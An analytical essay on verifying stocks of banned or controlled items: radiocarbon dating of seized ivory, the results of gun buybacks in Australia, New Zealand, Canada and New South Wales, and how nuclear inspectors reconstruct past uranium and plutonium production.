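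Recycled CFCs could be chemically identical to new ones, but ivory contains evidence of its age. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. The level has fallen since the mid-1960s as oceans and plants absorbed the extra carbon-14. Elephants take in this carbon by eating plants, and their tusks grow from the base every day. A laboratory can therefore estimate when an elephant died by measuring the carbon-14 in the newest ivory, at the base, and looking up when plants contained that much.

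Most carbon-14 levels occurred twice, once while the level was rising and once while it was falling. A second sample from nearer the tip, where the ivory is older, can show which date is right. If the older ivory contains more carbon-14, the level was falling when the elephant died.

*Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations* (Cerling, Barnette and Chesson, 2016) tested 231 samples from 14 seizures of at least half a tonne each, made between 2002 and 2014. About 90 per cent came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one sample was much older, from an elephant dead for about 19 years, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Illegal Ivory Almost all from Recent Killing, Study Finds*.

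Chesson told the University of Utah that little or no old ivory of the kind governments store was reaching the black market. That is a fair conclusion about large shipments from Africa, which the team tested. The dates also make it less likely that the seizures after 2008 consisted mainly of tusks that smugglers had stored for years. But 14 seizures are a small sample, and they are weak evidence about the trade in single carvings.

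It is also harder to tell from a carving when the elephant died. A tusk grows for decades, so a piece carved from its tip may date to the 1960s even if the elephant was killed in 1995.

Without dating the tusks seized this year, we can't tell whether poachers are killing more elephants or traders are emptying old stores. Stiles (2026), in *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?*, lists large seizures in Zambia, Tanzania, Vietnam and Laos and sees them as a sign of organised crime. In August, Vietnamese officers found 1.2 tons of ivory hidden in timber (Associated Press, *Authorities in Vietnam discover more than a ton of concealed ivory*, 2026).

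### Banning, burning and counting

The 1989 ban left each government to regulate domestic sales, and several of the largest markets have since closed. The United States banned most ivory sales in 2016, China closed its legal market at the end of 2017, and Hong Kong closed its market at the end of 2021. Britain's ban took effect in 2022. These laws exempt some old pieces. For example, Britain allows sales of registered items from before 1947 that contain less than 10 per cent ivory. Japan has kept a legal domestic market.

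Other governments have destroyed their stocks. Kenya burned ivory worth about $3 million in 1989 and another 105 tonnes in April 2016, according to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*, which counts 21 countries that have destroyed ivory since 1989. Conservation Action Trust's *Why we should burn the ivory* argues that burning convinces speculators that governments will never supply the market, so ivory is not worth hoarding. It adds that all African countries with elephants would have to burn their stocks together, or poachers and thieves would turn to the countries that had not.

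A government that burns its ivory also gives up a possible deterrent. The economists Michael Kremer and Charles Morcom argued in 2000 that a government could keep its ivory and promise to sell it if elephants became scarce. Speculators would then have less reason to hoard, because the sale would lower prices just when they hoped to profit. This works only if speculators believe CITES would allow the sale.

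Recent votes give them little reason to. In 2019 members rejected a proposal from Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe by 101 votes to 23 (Mongabay, *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit*, 2019). At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, Namibia asked to sell 46 tonnes, with support from Japan, China, Botswana and Tanzania (Mail & Guardian). It lost by 81 to 22, with 14 abstentions (Steynberg and Smit, *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*). A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes for or against to pass, and support rose only from 19 to 21 per cent.

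Ivory stocks keep growing where governments can't sell them and are unwilling to burn them. Botswana holds about 300 tonnes, nearly three times what China and Japan bought in 2008, according to Masendu's *Botswana holds multi-billion Pula in ivory stockpile* (2026). The Samarkand conference encouraged members to report their stocks as of December 2025, partly to help find new ways to fund conservation (CITES's *Sustainable financing for the conservation and management of African elephants* (2025)).

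Under CITES's *Ivory stockpiles* (2025), another decision from the conference, a standing committee must consider action against members that fail to secure their ivory or to provide yearly inventories of government stocks and significant private ones. The committee was to discuss the matter at its 81st meeting, which ended in Geneva in November 2026 (ATC News' *CITES strengthens wildlife trade controls, anti-trafficking measures at Geneva meeting* (2026)), and again at its 82nd.

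## Programme counts and death statistics: compulsory firearm buybacks

In most countries, the owner of an old ivory carving may keep it, even where selling it is illegal. A compulsory buyback instead requires owners to hand over banned firearms, and paying them avoids much of the legal dispute over compensation.

### Australia in 1996 and 1997

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and the federal government persuaded every state and territory to adopt a National Firearms Agreement. According to the book chapter *The main reforms*, the resulting laws banned the import, sale, ownership and use of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, and introduced registration of all guns as part of a new licensing system.

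The government paid owners the market value of the banned guns, which depended on make and type. It funded this with a one-off increase of 0.2 percentage points in the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund public health care. According to *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), the government aimed to raise about A$500 million.

Australia's buyback ran from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997 in most states. The audit office put the number of guns surrendered at about 640,000. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) puts it at more than 650,000, about a fifth of all guns in the country. Most of the remaining guns were still legal, so this share is not a compliance rate. Nobody knew how many guns of the banned types existed, partly because some states had not registered rifles and shotguns before 1996.

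In South Australia, about 34,000 licence holders surrendered 52,365 guns, according to the Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999). Police spent two years looking for the rest, then stopped with hundreds of banned weapons still in circulation. A few hundred would be around 1 per cent of the number surrendered, but that count would leave out guns the police did not know about.

Surveys suggest that the buyback reached many homes. Leigh and Neill report that 15 per cent of Australian households had a gun in 1992 and 8 per cent in 2000. Australia had roughly 6.5 million households in the mid-1990s, so the fall represents about 450,000 households. If people across the country handed in an average of 1.5 guns each, as they did in South Australia, only about 420,000 people took part, and some of them kept other guns. Some households must therefore have given up their guns for other reasons,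 or kept them but stopped telling interviewers.

### New Zealand in 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Within four weeks, New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns, along with certain magazines and parts. From 20 June to 20 December, owners could hand in these items at any of 605 local collection events, where a machine press bent each gun in three places. *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), by the Office of the Auditor-General, is the best account of the scheme.

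The accounting firm KPMG drew up New Zealand's initial list of base prices for more than 300 types and brands of gun. Owners received 95 per cent of the base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70 per cent for a used one and 25 per cent for one in poor condition. Assessors put 58 per cent of the guns in the top grade and 2 per cent in the bottom one. People without a licence could hand in a gun without being prosecuted, but were not paid for it.

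Some owners instead had an approved gunsmith permanently alter their guns to meet the new rules, for instance by reducing the number of rounds a gun could fire. The police paid up to NZ$300 towards the work on each gun. This option started only in mid-September, because the trade was unregulated and the police first had to decide which gunsmiths to approve. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by 21 December. Pest controllers, collectors and museums could also apply to keep banned guns, and the police received 1,750 applications.

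By 13 February 2020, the police had recorded 61,332 guns as collected or modified. They expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, less than the NZ$150 million budgeted. They expected administration to cost up to NZ$35 million, against a planned NZ$18 million. They had made the original administration estimate quickly, with limited information about the Australian scheme and before they knew the full cost of the software. Compensation and administration together come to about NZ$2,500 a gun, including about NZ$570 for administration. The true cost per gun was a little lower, because the compensation also covered magazines and parts.

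The state accident insurer, ACC, offered to pay up to NZ$40 million of the compensation. It had calculated that each dollar would save NZ$1.76 in injury claims over 20 years. Auditors found the assumptions reasonable but heavily dependent on judgement.

### A count without a register

To calculate the compliance rate, the police needed to know how many banned guns there had been. In March 2019 they started from an estimate of about 1.15 million guns of all kinds, including 758,811 rifles. They guessed that the new law banned between 5 and 20 per cent of the rifles and 1 or 2 per cent of the shotguns, and added the military-style guns they had on record. Each extra percentage point of rifles assumed to be banned adds about 7,600 guns to the total, so the total depends mostly on the guess about rifles.

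| Estimate of banned guns | Number | 61,332 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Police, March 2019, low | 54,910 | 112% |
| Police, March 2019, high | 172,525 | 36% |
| Police, April 2019, high | 240,000 | 26% |

The lowest estimate was evidently too low, since the police accounted for more guns than that. Under the other estimates, the scheme could have been fairly successful or could have missed as many as three-quarters of the guns. Because of this uncertainty, the Auditor-General reached no conclusion on compliance and could not say whether the scheme was worth its cost.

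The result was much clearer for military-style semi-automatics. Before 2019, owners of these guns needed a special endorsement on their licence, and the police kept a record of the guns, which listed 15,037. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through the dealer buyback or an application process. Together these made up 95 per cent of the recorded guns. The police were able to follow up on the remaining 817 because they knew which owners to call.

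Even this list was imperfect, and earlier versions had only 13,175 guns. It is also a poor guide to owners who were not on it, because people who know that the police have a record of their gun have more reason to hand it in. Owners accounted for about 51,000 banned guns that were not on the list, which was 23 per cent of the highest police estimate of such guns.

New Zealand once had a wider register, but a check found errors in 66 per cent of its entries. The authorities decided that a paper register cost more than it was worth, and under a 1983 law they switched to licensing owners and stopped registering most guns. Keeping a good register would have meant maintaining it through decades when few people saw much use for it.

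Better research in 2019 could not have made up for the missing list. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which reviewed the estimates for the police, thought confidence in them would stay low even after significant investment. Import records used categories that did not match the ban. Owners could also turn a legal semi-automatic into a restricted one by fitting a large magazine, so the number of banned guns could change without any gun sales.

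### Deaths after the Australian buyback

Researchers have studied deaths in Australia far more than in New Zealand, because Australia's buyback was larger and took place more than twenty years earlier. Leigh and Neill report that gun suicides fell by 65 per cent between 1995 and 2006, from 2.2 to 0.8 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other methods fell by 27 per cent. Gun homicides fell by 59 per cent, from 0.37 to 0.15 per 100,000, but so did homicides without guns. Gun deaths had already been falling for decades before 1996, and researchers disagree about what would have happened without the new laws.

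Simon Chapman, a public health researcher, and colleagues (2006) fitted one trend to gun deaths before the laws and another to gun deaths after them. Deaths fell at least twice as fast after the laws. The change was statistically significant for suicide but not for homicide. This method cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of other changes around 1996, such as better treatment for depression. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran (2007) used a similar method and got similar numbers, but interpreted them very differently.

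Chapman and two colleagues returned to the question in 2016 with data up to 2013. They again found that gun deaths had fallen faster after 1996 than before, but by then suicides and homicides without guns were falling as well. They concluded that they could not tell whether the gun laws had caused the change.

Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi (2010) looked for a structural break, a point at which the pattern in a series changes. They built a model that predicts each year's death rate from earlier years and tested whether it stopped fitting around 1997. They found no break in gun or non-gun deaths. This is limited evidence against the laws, because the test could miss a real effect. Australia had about 67 gun homicides in 1995, and chance alone could easily change that number by eight or so from year to year. A 10 per cent fall, or about seven fewer deaths a year, could be hard to distinguish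 from that variation. A test for a sudden break may also miss an effect that builds up slowly.

Leigh and Neill compared states instead. In simplified form, their approach was

change in a state's death rate = change common to all states + effect × guns bought back per 100,000 people + chance

Suppose people in one state hand in 4,000 guns per 100,000 residents and its gun suicide rate falls by 1.5, while in another state the figures are 2,000 guns and 0.8. The first state collected 2,000 more guns per 100,000 residents, and its rate fell by 0.7 more. A national improvement in mental health care that lowered both rates equally would not affect that 0.7 difference.

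Using the actual data, they estimated that buying back 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, roughly the national figure, cut gun suicides by close to 80 per cent. Suicides by other methods did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that people had switched methods. The estimated effect on gun homicides was similar in size but much less precise.

Comparing states accounts for national changes better than the other designs do, but Australia has only eight states and territories. Those that surrendered more guns per person may also be more rural, with different trends in suicide. Leigh and Neill allowed for separate trends in each state and still found the effect. I trust the direction of the effect more than its estimated size, because an 80 per cent cut from the 1995 rate would leave 0.44 gun suicides per 100,000, well below the 0.8 recorded in 2006. The estimate also implies that,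 without the buyback, gun suicides would have risen after years of decline.

The most striking figures are for mass shootings. Chapman and colleagues counted 13 in Australia between 1979 and 1996 and none in the following decade. At the earlier rate, Australia would have had about seven in that decade. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate, the chance of none would be less than 1 in 1,000. However, attackers sometimes copy one another, so attacks may cluster, which would make a long gap more likely. New Zealand, which left these guns legal, also had no comparable shooting between early 1997 and 2019, though a long gap is less surprising in a country with about a fifth of the population.

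RAND reviewed the Australian research and judged that the strongest evidence is consistent with a fall in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but said that other changes at the time might account for some of the fall.

### The buyback or the licensing rules?

The 1996 agreement combined a ban, a buyback, registration and licensing, and national death figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing states helps only partly, because the agreement made state laws more alike, so states with loose rules had to change the most. If people in those states also surrendered the most guns, some of the effect that Leigh and Neill attribute to the buyback may be due to licensing.

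Victoria tightened its gun laws around 1988, so it offers some evidence on rules without a national buyback. Joan Ozanne-Smith and colleagues (2004) found that gun deaths then fell faster in Victoria than elsewhere until 1995, and faster elsewhere from 1997 to 2000, after the other states had tightened their laws too. Leigh and Neill object that the second comparison treats Victoria as unaffected by the 1996 agreement, although people there surrendered more guns than people in many other states. This objection does not apply to the comparison up to 1995.

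American cities have paid for guns without banning them. Studies of buybacks in Seattle in 1992 and St. Louis in 1991 and 1994 found little effect on deaths or violent crime. The economist Steven Levitt gave three reasons: people hand in the guns least likely to be used in crime, they can easily buy replacements, and the schemes are small. Payment alone therefore seems to have little effect. In Australia, the ban made guns hard to replace, and the country had no factories making guns for its shops. The evidence for the whole Australian package is better than for any one part of it.

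### Canada's unfinished buyback

In May 2020 the Canadian cabinet banned about 1,500 gun models and variants, including the AR-15, and has since extended the list to more than 2,500. Individual owners could not apply for payment until January 2026. By the end of March, 37,869 of them had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026).

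Officials had set aside almost C$250 million for about 136,000 guns, according to CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026). Owners declared over 67,000, about half that number. But 136,000 is a planning figure rather than a count. Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so many of the banned guns were on no current federal list.

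A declaration is only a promise to hand in a gun. The gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026) complained in November that the government had not disclosed how many guns it had recovered. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) put the share surrendered at 41 per cent, which would be about 56,000 guns if it refers to the expected 136,000. *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* (Rebel News) described an official entry for payments to individuals that gave no dates. The $58.4 million would cover only about 32,000 guns at the budgeted average of about C$1,840 each, so either the payments were incomplete or one of the figures is misleading.

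Canada's buyback programme does not operate in Alberta or Saskatchewan because of provincial laws. Owners declared 7,334 guns in Alberta and 1,255 in Saskatchewan, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026). PolySeSouvient reports that these guns, about 13 per cent of the national total, remain uncollected. Both provinces, along with Ontario, support a legal challenge to the ban.

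The Supreme Court of Canada heard that challenge on 9 and 10 November 2026. An amnesty protecting owners from prosecution was due to end on 30 October, but the government extended it until 90 days after the Court rules, which should happen by the end of 2027 (Otis 2026, *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach ‘end of the line’*). The government did not extend the deadline for claiming payment.

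Owners who missed that deadline are in effect betting that the Court will strike down the ban. If the government offered C$1,800 for a gun and its owner saw an even chance of the ban falling, waiting would leave the owner with either the gun or nothing. Waiting would therefore make sense only if the gun were worth more than C$3,600 to the owner, or if the owner doubted that anyone would enforce the ban.

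### New South Wales after the Bondi attack

After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new national buyback. Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The other six states and territories have either set up their own similar schemes or ruled one out.

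New South Wales now limits most licence holders to four guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). The new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 licence holders (Xinhua, *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack*, 2026). Owners receive a fixed payment of A$450 to A$1,000 for most guns, and from early 2027 they can claim up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones.

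In the first month, from 2 November, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 4 per cent of the guns affected. It is too early to conclude much from these figures, because surrenders in New Zealand rose towards the end and owners of expensive guns in New South Wales have good reason to wait for the higher payments.

A patchwork of state schemes also lacks the national coverage of the 1996 buyback. Leigh and Neill argued that this coverage mattered because owners could not simply cross a state border to buy a replacement. Public health experts have criticised the current differences between states' gun laws for putting communities at risk, according to The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026).

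### Which schemes are compulsory

Governments sometimes call a buyback voluntary when only the payment is optional. Canadian owners, for example, did not have to apply for compensation, but they must still dispose of their guns or have them deactivated before the amnesty ends.

| Scheme | May owners keep the guns? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | No, for the banned types | About 640,000 to 650,000 surrendered |
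| New Zealand, 2019 | Only with a permit or after modification | 61,332 collected or modified |
| Canada, individual owners, 2026 | Not after the amnesty, unless deactivated | More than 67,000 declared |
| New South Wales, from November 2026 | Not above the new limit | 1,949 surrendered in the first month |
| Seattle, 1992, and St. Louis, 1991 and 1994 | Yes | Little effect on deaths or violent crime |

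### What owners object to

Most of the crime guns that the RCMP traced to a known source in 2023 and 2024 came from inside Canada, according to internal police reports described in The Canadian Press' *Most crime guns traced by RCMP came from within Canada* (2026). Many owners say that they do not commit gun crime and that criminals use smuggled weapons. The tracing results counter the second claim, but they do not show that the guns were of the banned types or that lawful owners had supplied them.

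Canadian owners also argue that many of the banned guns are suitable for hunting and sport, and the law forbids the cabinet to ban a gun that it considers reasonable for those uses. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the cabinet could weigh public safety in deciding what is reasonable (Bronskill, 2026, *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada*). Gun-control groups complain that the ban covers too few guns. PolySeSouvient points out that the SKS, a semi-automatic rifle often used in Canadian mass shootings, is still legal, so an owner could spend the compensation on one.

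In New Zealand the objections were mainly about results and cost. The Council of Licenced Firearms Owners' *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims* called the scheme an "abject failure" that had recovered as little as a quarter of the guns. That fraction is possible, but it relies on the highest police estimate. The opposition National Party's *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent* blamed the police for not reconciling their import records with those of customs. Reconciling them might have narrowed the range of estimates somewhat, though the categories in the records did not match the ban.

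Compensation is disputed in Canada. Dhaliwal (2026) reports in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* that Rod Giltaca, who leads the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, accused the government of abandoning its promises to pay. The government replies that everyone who declared a gun in time will be paid once officials have validated it, and that owners knew the deadline. That is a reasonable reply to people who chose to wait, but less so to those in Alberta and Saskatchewan who declared their guns and have nowhere to take them.

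Money also cannot replace a family heirloom, so New Zealand let owners apply to keep guns as heirlooms or mementos for a fee of NZ$204. It trained its staff to treat people with sympathy. In interviews at 19 collection events, 93 per cent of owners described the experience as positive, but these interviews left out the owners who objected most strongly and stayed at home.

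## Physical reconstruction: checking a state's account of past nuclear material

New Zealand's police could count the guns that owners handed in but not the ones they kept. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a state declares its uranium and plutonium. They have an advantage, though, because weapons material comes from large plants, and they can check the declaration against the plants' logs, waste and electricity use.

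### Safeguards and the initial report

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements, seals and cameras the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept them on all its nuclear material. A state first has 30 days to send an initial report listing the material it held at the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement took effect. The report does not have to include uranium that has only been concentrated from ore, because full safeguards start at a later stage of processing.

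A state's initial report can be correct without being complete. If a state lists 100 cylinders of enriched uranium and hides another, inspectors could weigh and sample the 100 for years without discovering the extra one. Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked correctness. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA's members began to demand checks on completeness as well. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access to information and places for these checks.

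### The material that states need not declare

Most of the world's weapons material is outside this system. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China offer some civilian sites for inspection but do not have to declare their military stocks. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept inspections only at particular sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These nine states hold almost all of the highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for use in them.

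Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, but they disagree about whether it should also cover the legacy stock. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, adopted a mandate that left the question open. In 2009 its members agreed to start talks, but Pakistan then blocked them. Some diplomats write the treaty's initials as FM(C)T, with the C for "cut-off" in brackets, to avoid taking sides.

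Pakistan argues that a treaty banning only new production would make its disadvantage against India permanent. Many states without nuclear weapons also want the treaty to cover old stocks, because the existing material is enough for tens of thousands of weapons. The nuclear-armed states could go on building warheads for decades without producing any more material. If inspectors found undeclared plutonium after the treaty took effect, its owner could also falsely claim that it was made earlier. A laboratory could test that claim by dating the plutonium, but owners rarely let outsiders sample weapons material.

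India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states want the treaty to cover only future production. They say a production ban is achievable, but a treaty that exposed the size of their arsenals would fail and leave production unrestricted. They can also point out that nobody can measure decades of past production exactly.

That last point is true, but it is a weak reason to postpone the work. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, far longer than the logs and reactors that inspectors could use to work out how much of it a state made. States that oppose covering old stocks could still preserve their records and take samples from old reactors before demolishing them. Doing so would keep a later agreement possible without revealing the size of anyone's arsenal. It would not satisfy Pakistan, which objects to the imbalance itself.

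### How a small error becomes a bomb's worth

Inspectors check a plant's production with a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material shipped out − closing stock

A hypothetical enrichment plant starts empty and receives natural uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant separates this uranium into an enriched product and a much larger amount of waste, known as depleted uranium or tails. The owner declares 220 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product, and inspectors measure 450 kilograms in the waste.

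700 − 220 − 450 = 30 kilograms unaccounted for

The 30-kilogram gap is more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. An error of 30 kilograms, or about 7 per cent, in the inspectors' figure for the waste could mean that nothing is missing, if the figure is too low, or that 60 kilograms are missing, if it is too high. With ten times as much uranium, an error of 0.7 per cent in the waste figure would produce the same gap. Better scales and samples reduce this uncertainty but do not eliminate it.

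### South Africa

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. In its initial report, sent on 30 October, the government listed hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium but did not mention that it had built nuclear weapons. South African engineers had dismantled six devices and an unfinished seventh, melted down the uranium, and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the agreement took effect.

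All of this uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. According to IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of almost two years after technical problems in 1979. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors wanted more, and also obtained the plant's accounts, figures for its electricity use since 1980, and the history of uranium flows between plants. Luckily, many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. The inspectors checked them at random and studied the periods when output had changed. South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

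The operating records agreed with one another and with the declared production, but the uranium-235 accounts did not balance. The managers had measured the valuable product carefully but the depleted uranium waste poorly, because it was worth little. They had also been unwilling to stop production and drain the equipment for an accurate stocktake.

Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used figures that South Africa had released to work out how much this mattered. The waste filled some 600 cylinders, typically in five or six layers, and its uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years. A sample from one layer could therefore be a poor guide to the whole cylinder. South Africa put the average at 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. For about 370,600 kilograms of waste, the usual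 margin of two standard deviations is

2 × 370,600 × 0.00071 ≈ 526 kilograms of uranium-235

The 526 kilograms is about 21 significant quantities. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, had said that this was more than five times the actual discrepancy in the accounts, which puts the discrepancy below 105 kilograms. Cochran guessed that it was at least 88 kilograms, since otherwise Stumpf would have said "six times". That would be about four significant quantities, or enough for two bombs of South Africa's inefficient design.

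South Africa maintained that the missing uranium was in the waste. Cochran replied that a better measurement could as easily widen the gap as close it, and urged the IAEA or the United States to make one. He estimated that the country had about 731 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, enough for 12 of its bombs. He reached that figure partly by subtracting the guessed discrepancy, so it is not independent evidence that the declaration was right.

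The inspectors also estimated how much the plant could have made. An enrichment plant has many stages, and each can do only a limited amount of separation in a day. Suppose a plant can make 10 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a month with every stage running, and its logs show 50 months of operation with four-fifths of the stages in use. It could have made at most 400 kilograms. This calculation does not depend on the waste, and to hide 50 kilograms the owner would have to falsify years of logs, electricity figures and feed records so that they still agreed with one another.

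For the real plant, the inspectors examined thousands of records. They also had to allow for chemical losses, peculiar to the plant's process, that reduced its output. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that further work on the periods of operation and shutdown had greatly reduced the discrepancy by September 1993, but it does not give the discrepancy's final size.

In 1992 the IAEA "found no evidence" that South Africa's list of material was incomplete. A year later it said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the plant could have made was "consistent with the amounts declared". The later statement is stronger because it rests on an estimate of possible production rather than on finding nothing wrong. Neither statement proves that South Africa had declared everything, and the IAEA had not yet resolved a similar discrepancy at a larger plant, which made only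 low-enriched uranium.

The 1992 visits show that a finding of "no evidence" can reveal little about a state's past activities. Inspectors went to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a metal building that the South Africans described as a store and workshop. They found no sign of nuclear testing, and no test had taken place. But after President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993, South Africa revealed that it had drilled two test shafts there in the 1970s. At the time of the visits, the government had given inspectors a broadly accurate list of its nuclear material but was still concealing what the material had been for.

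After the disclosure, the IAEA audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs. It concluded that all of it had come back. It could not do the same check on the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, because nobody had recorded the transfers. The government had also destroyed most of the weapons documents in the days before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, because papers that help verify a bomb programme may also help someone copy it.

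The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, attributes the 1993 result to adding up weapons uranium that South Africa had not previously reported. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account, in which the uranium was already under safeguards in 1991 and the comparison was with the initial report. Heinonen adds that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states for which the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

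### North Korea

North Korea declared in its initial report, sent in May 1992, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon plant where this had happened and sent the samples to laboratories.

Laboratories can estimate when plutonium was separated from used fuel because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, and new americium then builds up. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 13 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, the samples should have had one age. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had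 shown the inspectors.

The samples proved that the declaration was false but did not show by how much. A wipe from a work surface may come from an operation that yielded a few grams or several kilograms. To find out more, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the withdrawal in June.

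The fuel still in the Yongbyon reactor offered another way to check North Korea's account. If it was the original fuel from 1986, it should have been more heavily used than a replacement load from 1989, and the difference would have indicated whether North Korea had removed an earlier load to extract its plutonium. In 1994 North Korea took out the roughly 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed or keep track of where each had been. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that fuel and graphite can be measured only at certain times, often long after a reactor has made the plutonium, and that a state can stop cooperating before then. It proposes placing detectors near a running reactor to pick up antineutrinos, particles that the reactor inevitably emits. The detectors would be about as accurate and would provide information continuously until the state stopped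 cooperating. However, they cannot show what happened before they were installed.

### Nuclear archaeology

In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed checking how much plutonium a state had made by using changes in the permanent parts of its reactors, which remain after the fuel is removed. He called this approach nuclear archaeology.

The best-developed version uses graphite, which many plutonium reactors contain to slow down neutrons. Graphite includes traces of other elements, such as boron. Neutrons turn one boron isotope into lithium and leave the other almost unchanged, so the ratio between them shifts as the reactor runs. For an isotope that neutrons destroy,

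fraction left = e^(−σ × exposure)

Here σ measures how readily the isotope absorbs neutrons, and exposure is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Suppose an owner declares that a reactor made 100 kilograms of plutonium, which would have left half of the isotope in the graphite. If samples contain only a quarter, the exposure was twice as high, and the reactor probably made around 200 kilograms. Exposure varies within a real reactor, so inspectors need samples from many points and a computer model to estimate the exposure between them.

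Graphite measurements are better suited to estimating a reactor's total production than measurements of used fuel. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* notes that graphite records cumulative production directly, while fuel measurements need additional information. Fuel is still useful where inspectors can reach it. *Developing diagnostic tools for low-burnup reactor samples* (2017) uses isotope ratios in lightly used fuel to estimate its neutron exposure and the time since it left the reactor. If a state has demolished the reactor, tanks of waste from extracting its plutonium may remain. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) investigates this waste as a source of evidence about how a reactor was operated.

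Enrichment plants are harder to check because they have no neutrons to alter their walls. Fetter suggested measuring the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the waste. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes testing the plant's PTFE (Teflon) parts. Uranium gives off alpha particles, which damage the plastic to a depth that depends on the isotope. The damage changes how much heat the plastic releases when it recrystallises after melting. The researchers could detect the dose expected from making enough material for one weapon, and could distinguish weapons-grade production from reactor fuel production. An owner could defeat the test by replacing the plastic parts, so inspectors would also need to know how old the parts were.

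Such methods could help a great deal, because the paper puts the uncertainty in past production at 120 tonnes either way, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. But a percentage error matters more in a large programme. If graphite samples give a reactor's output to within 2 per cent, the error is 1 kilogram for a programme that made 50 kilograms of plutonium. For one that made 100 tonnes, it is 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities. Samples also cannot reveal where the plutonium went. (It is far less clear whether AI chips keep comparable traces of their past work.)

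### The American plutonium accounts

The United States has tried to account for its own plutonium, with full access to its plants, staff and secret records. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the US Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired about 111 tonnes by 1994. After subtracting what went into bombs, tests, waste and exports, and what had decayed, it could not account for 2.8 tonnes. This is only 2.5 per cent of the total but equals 350 significant quantities. An update in 2012 reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes.

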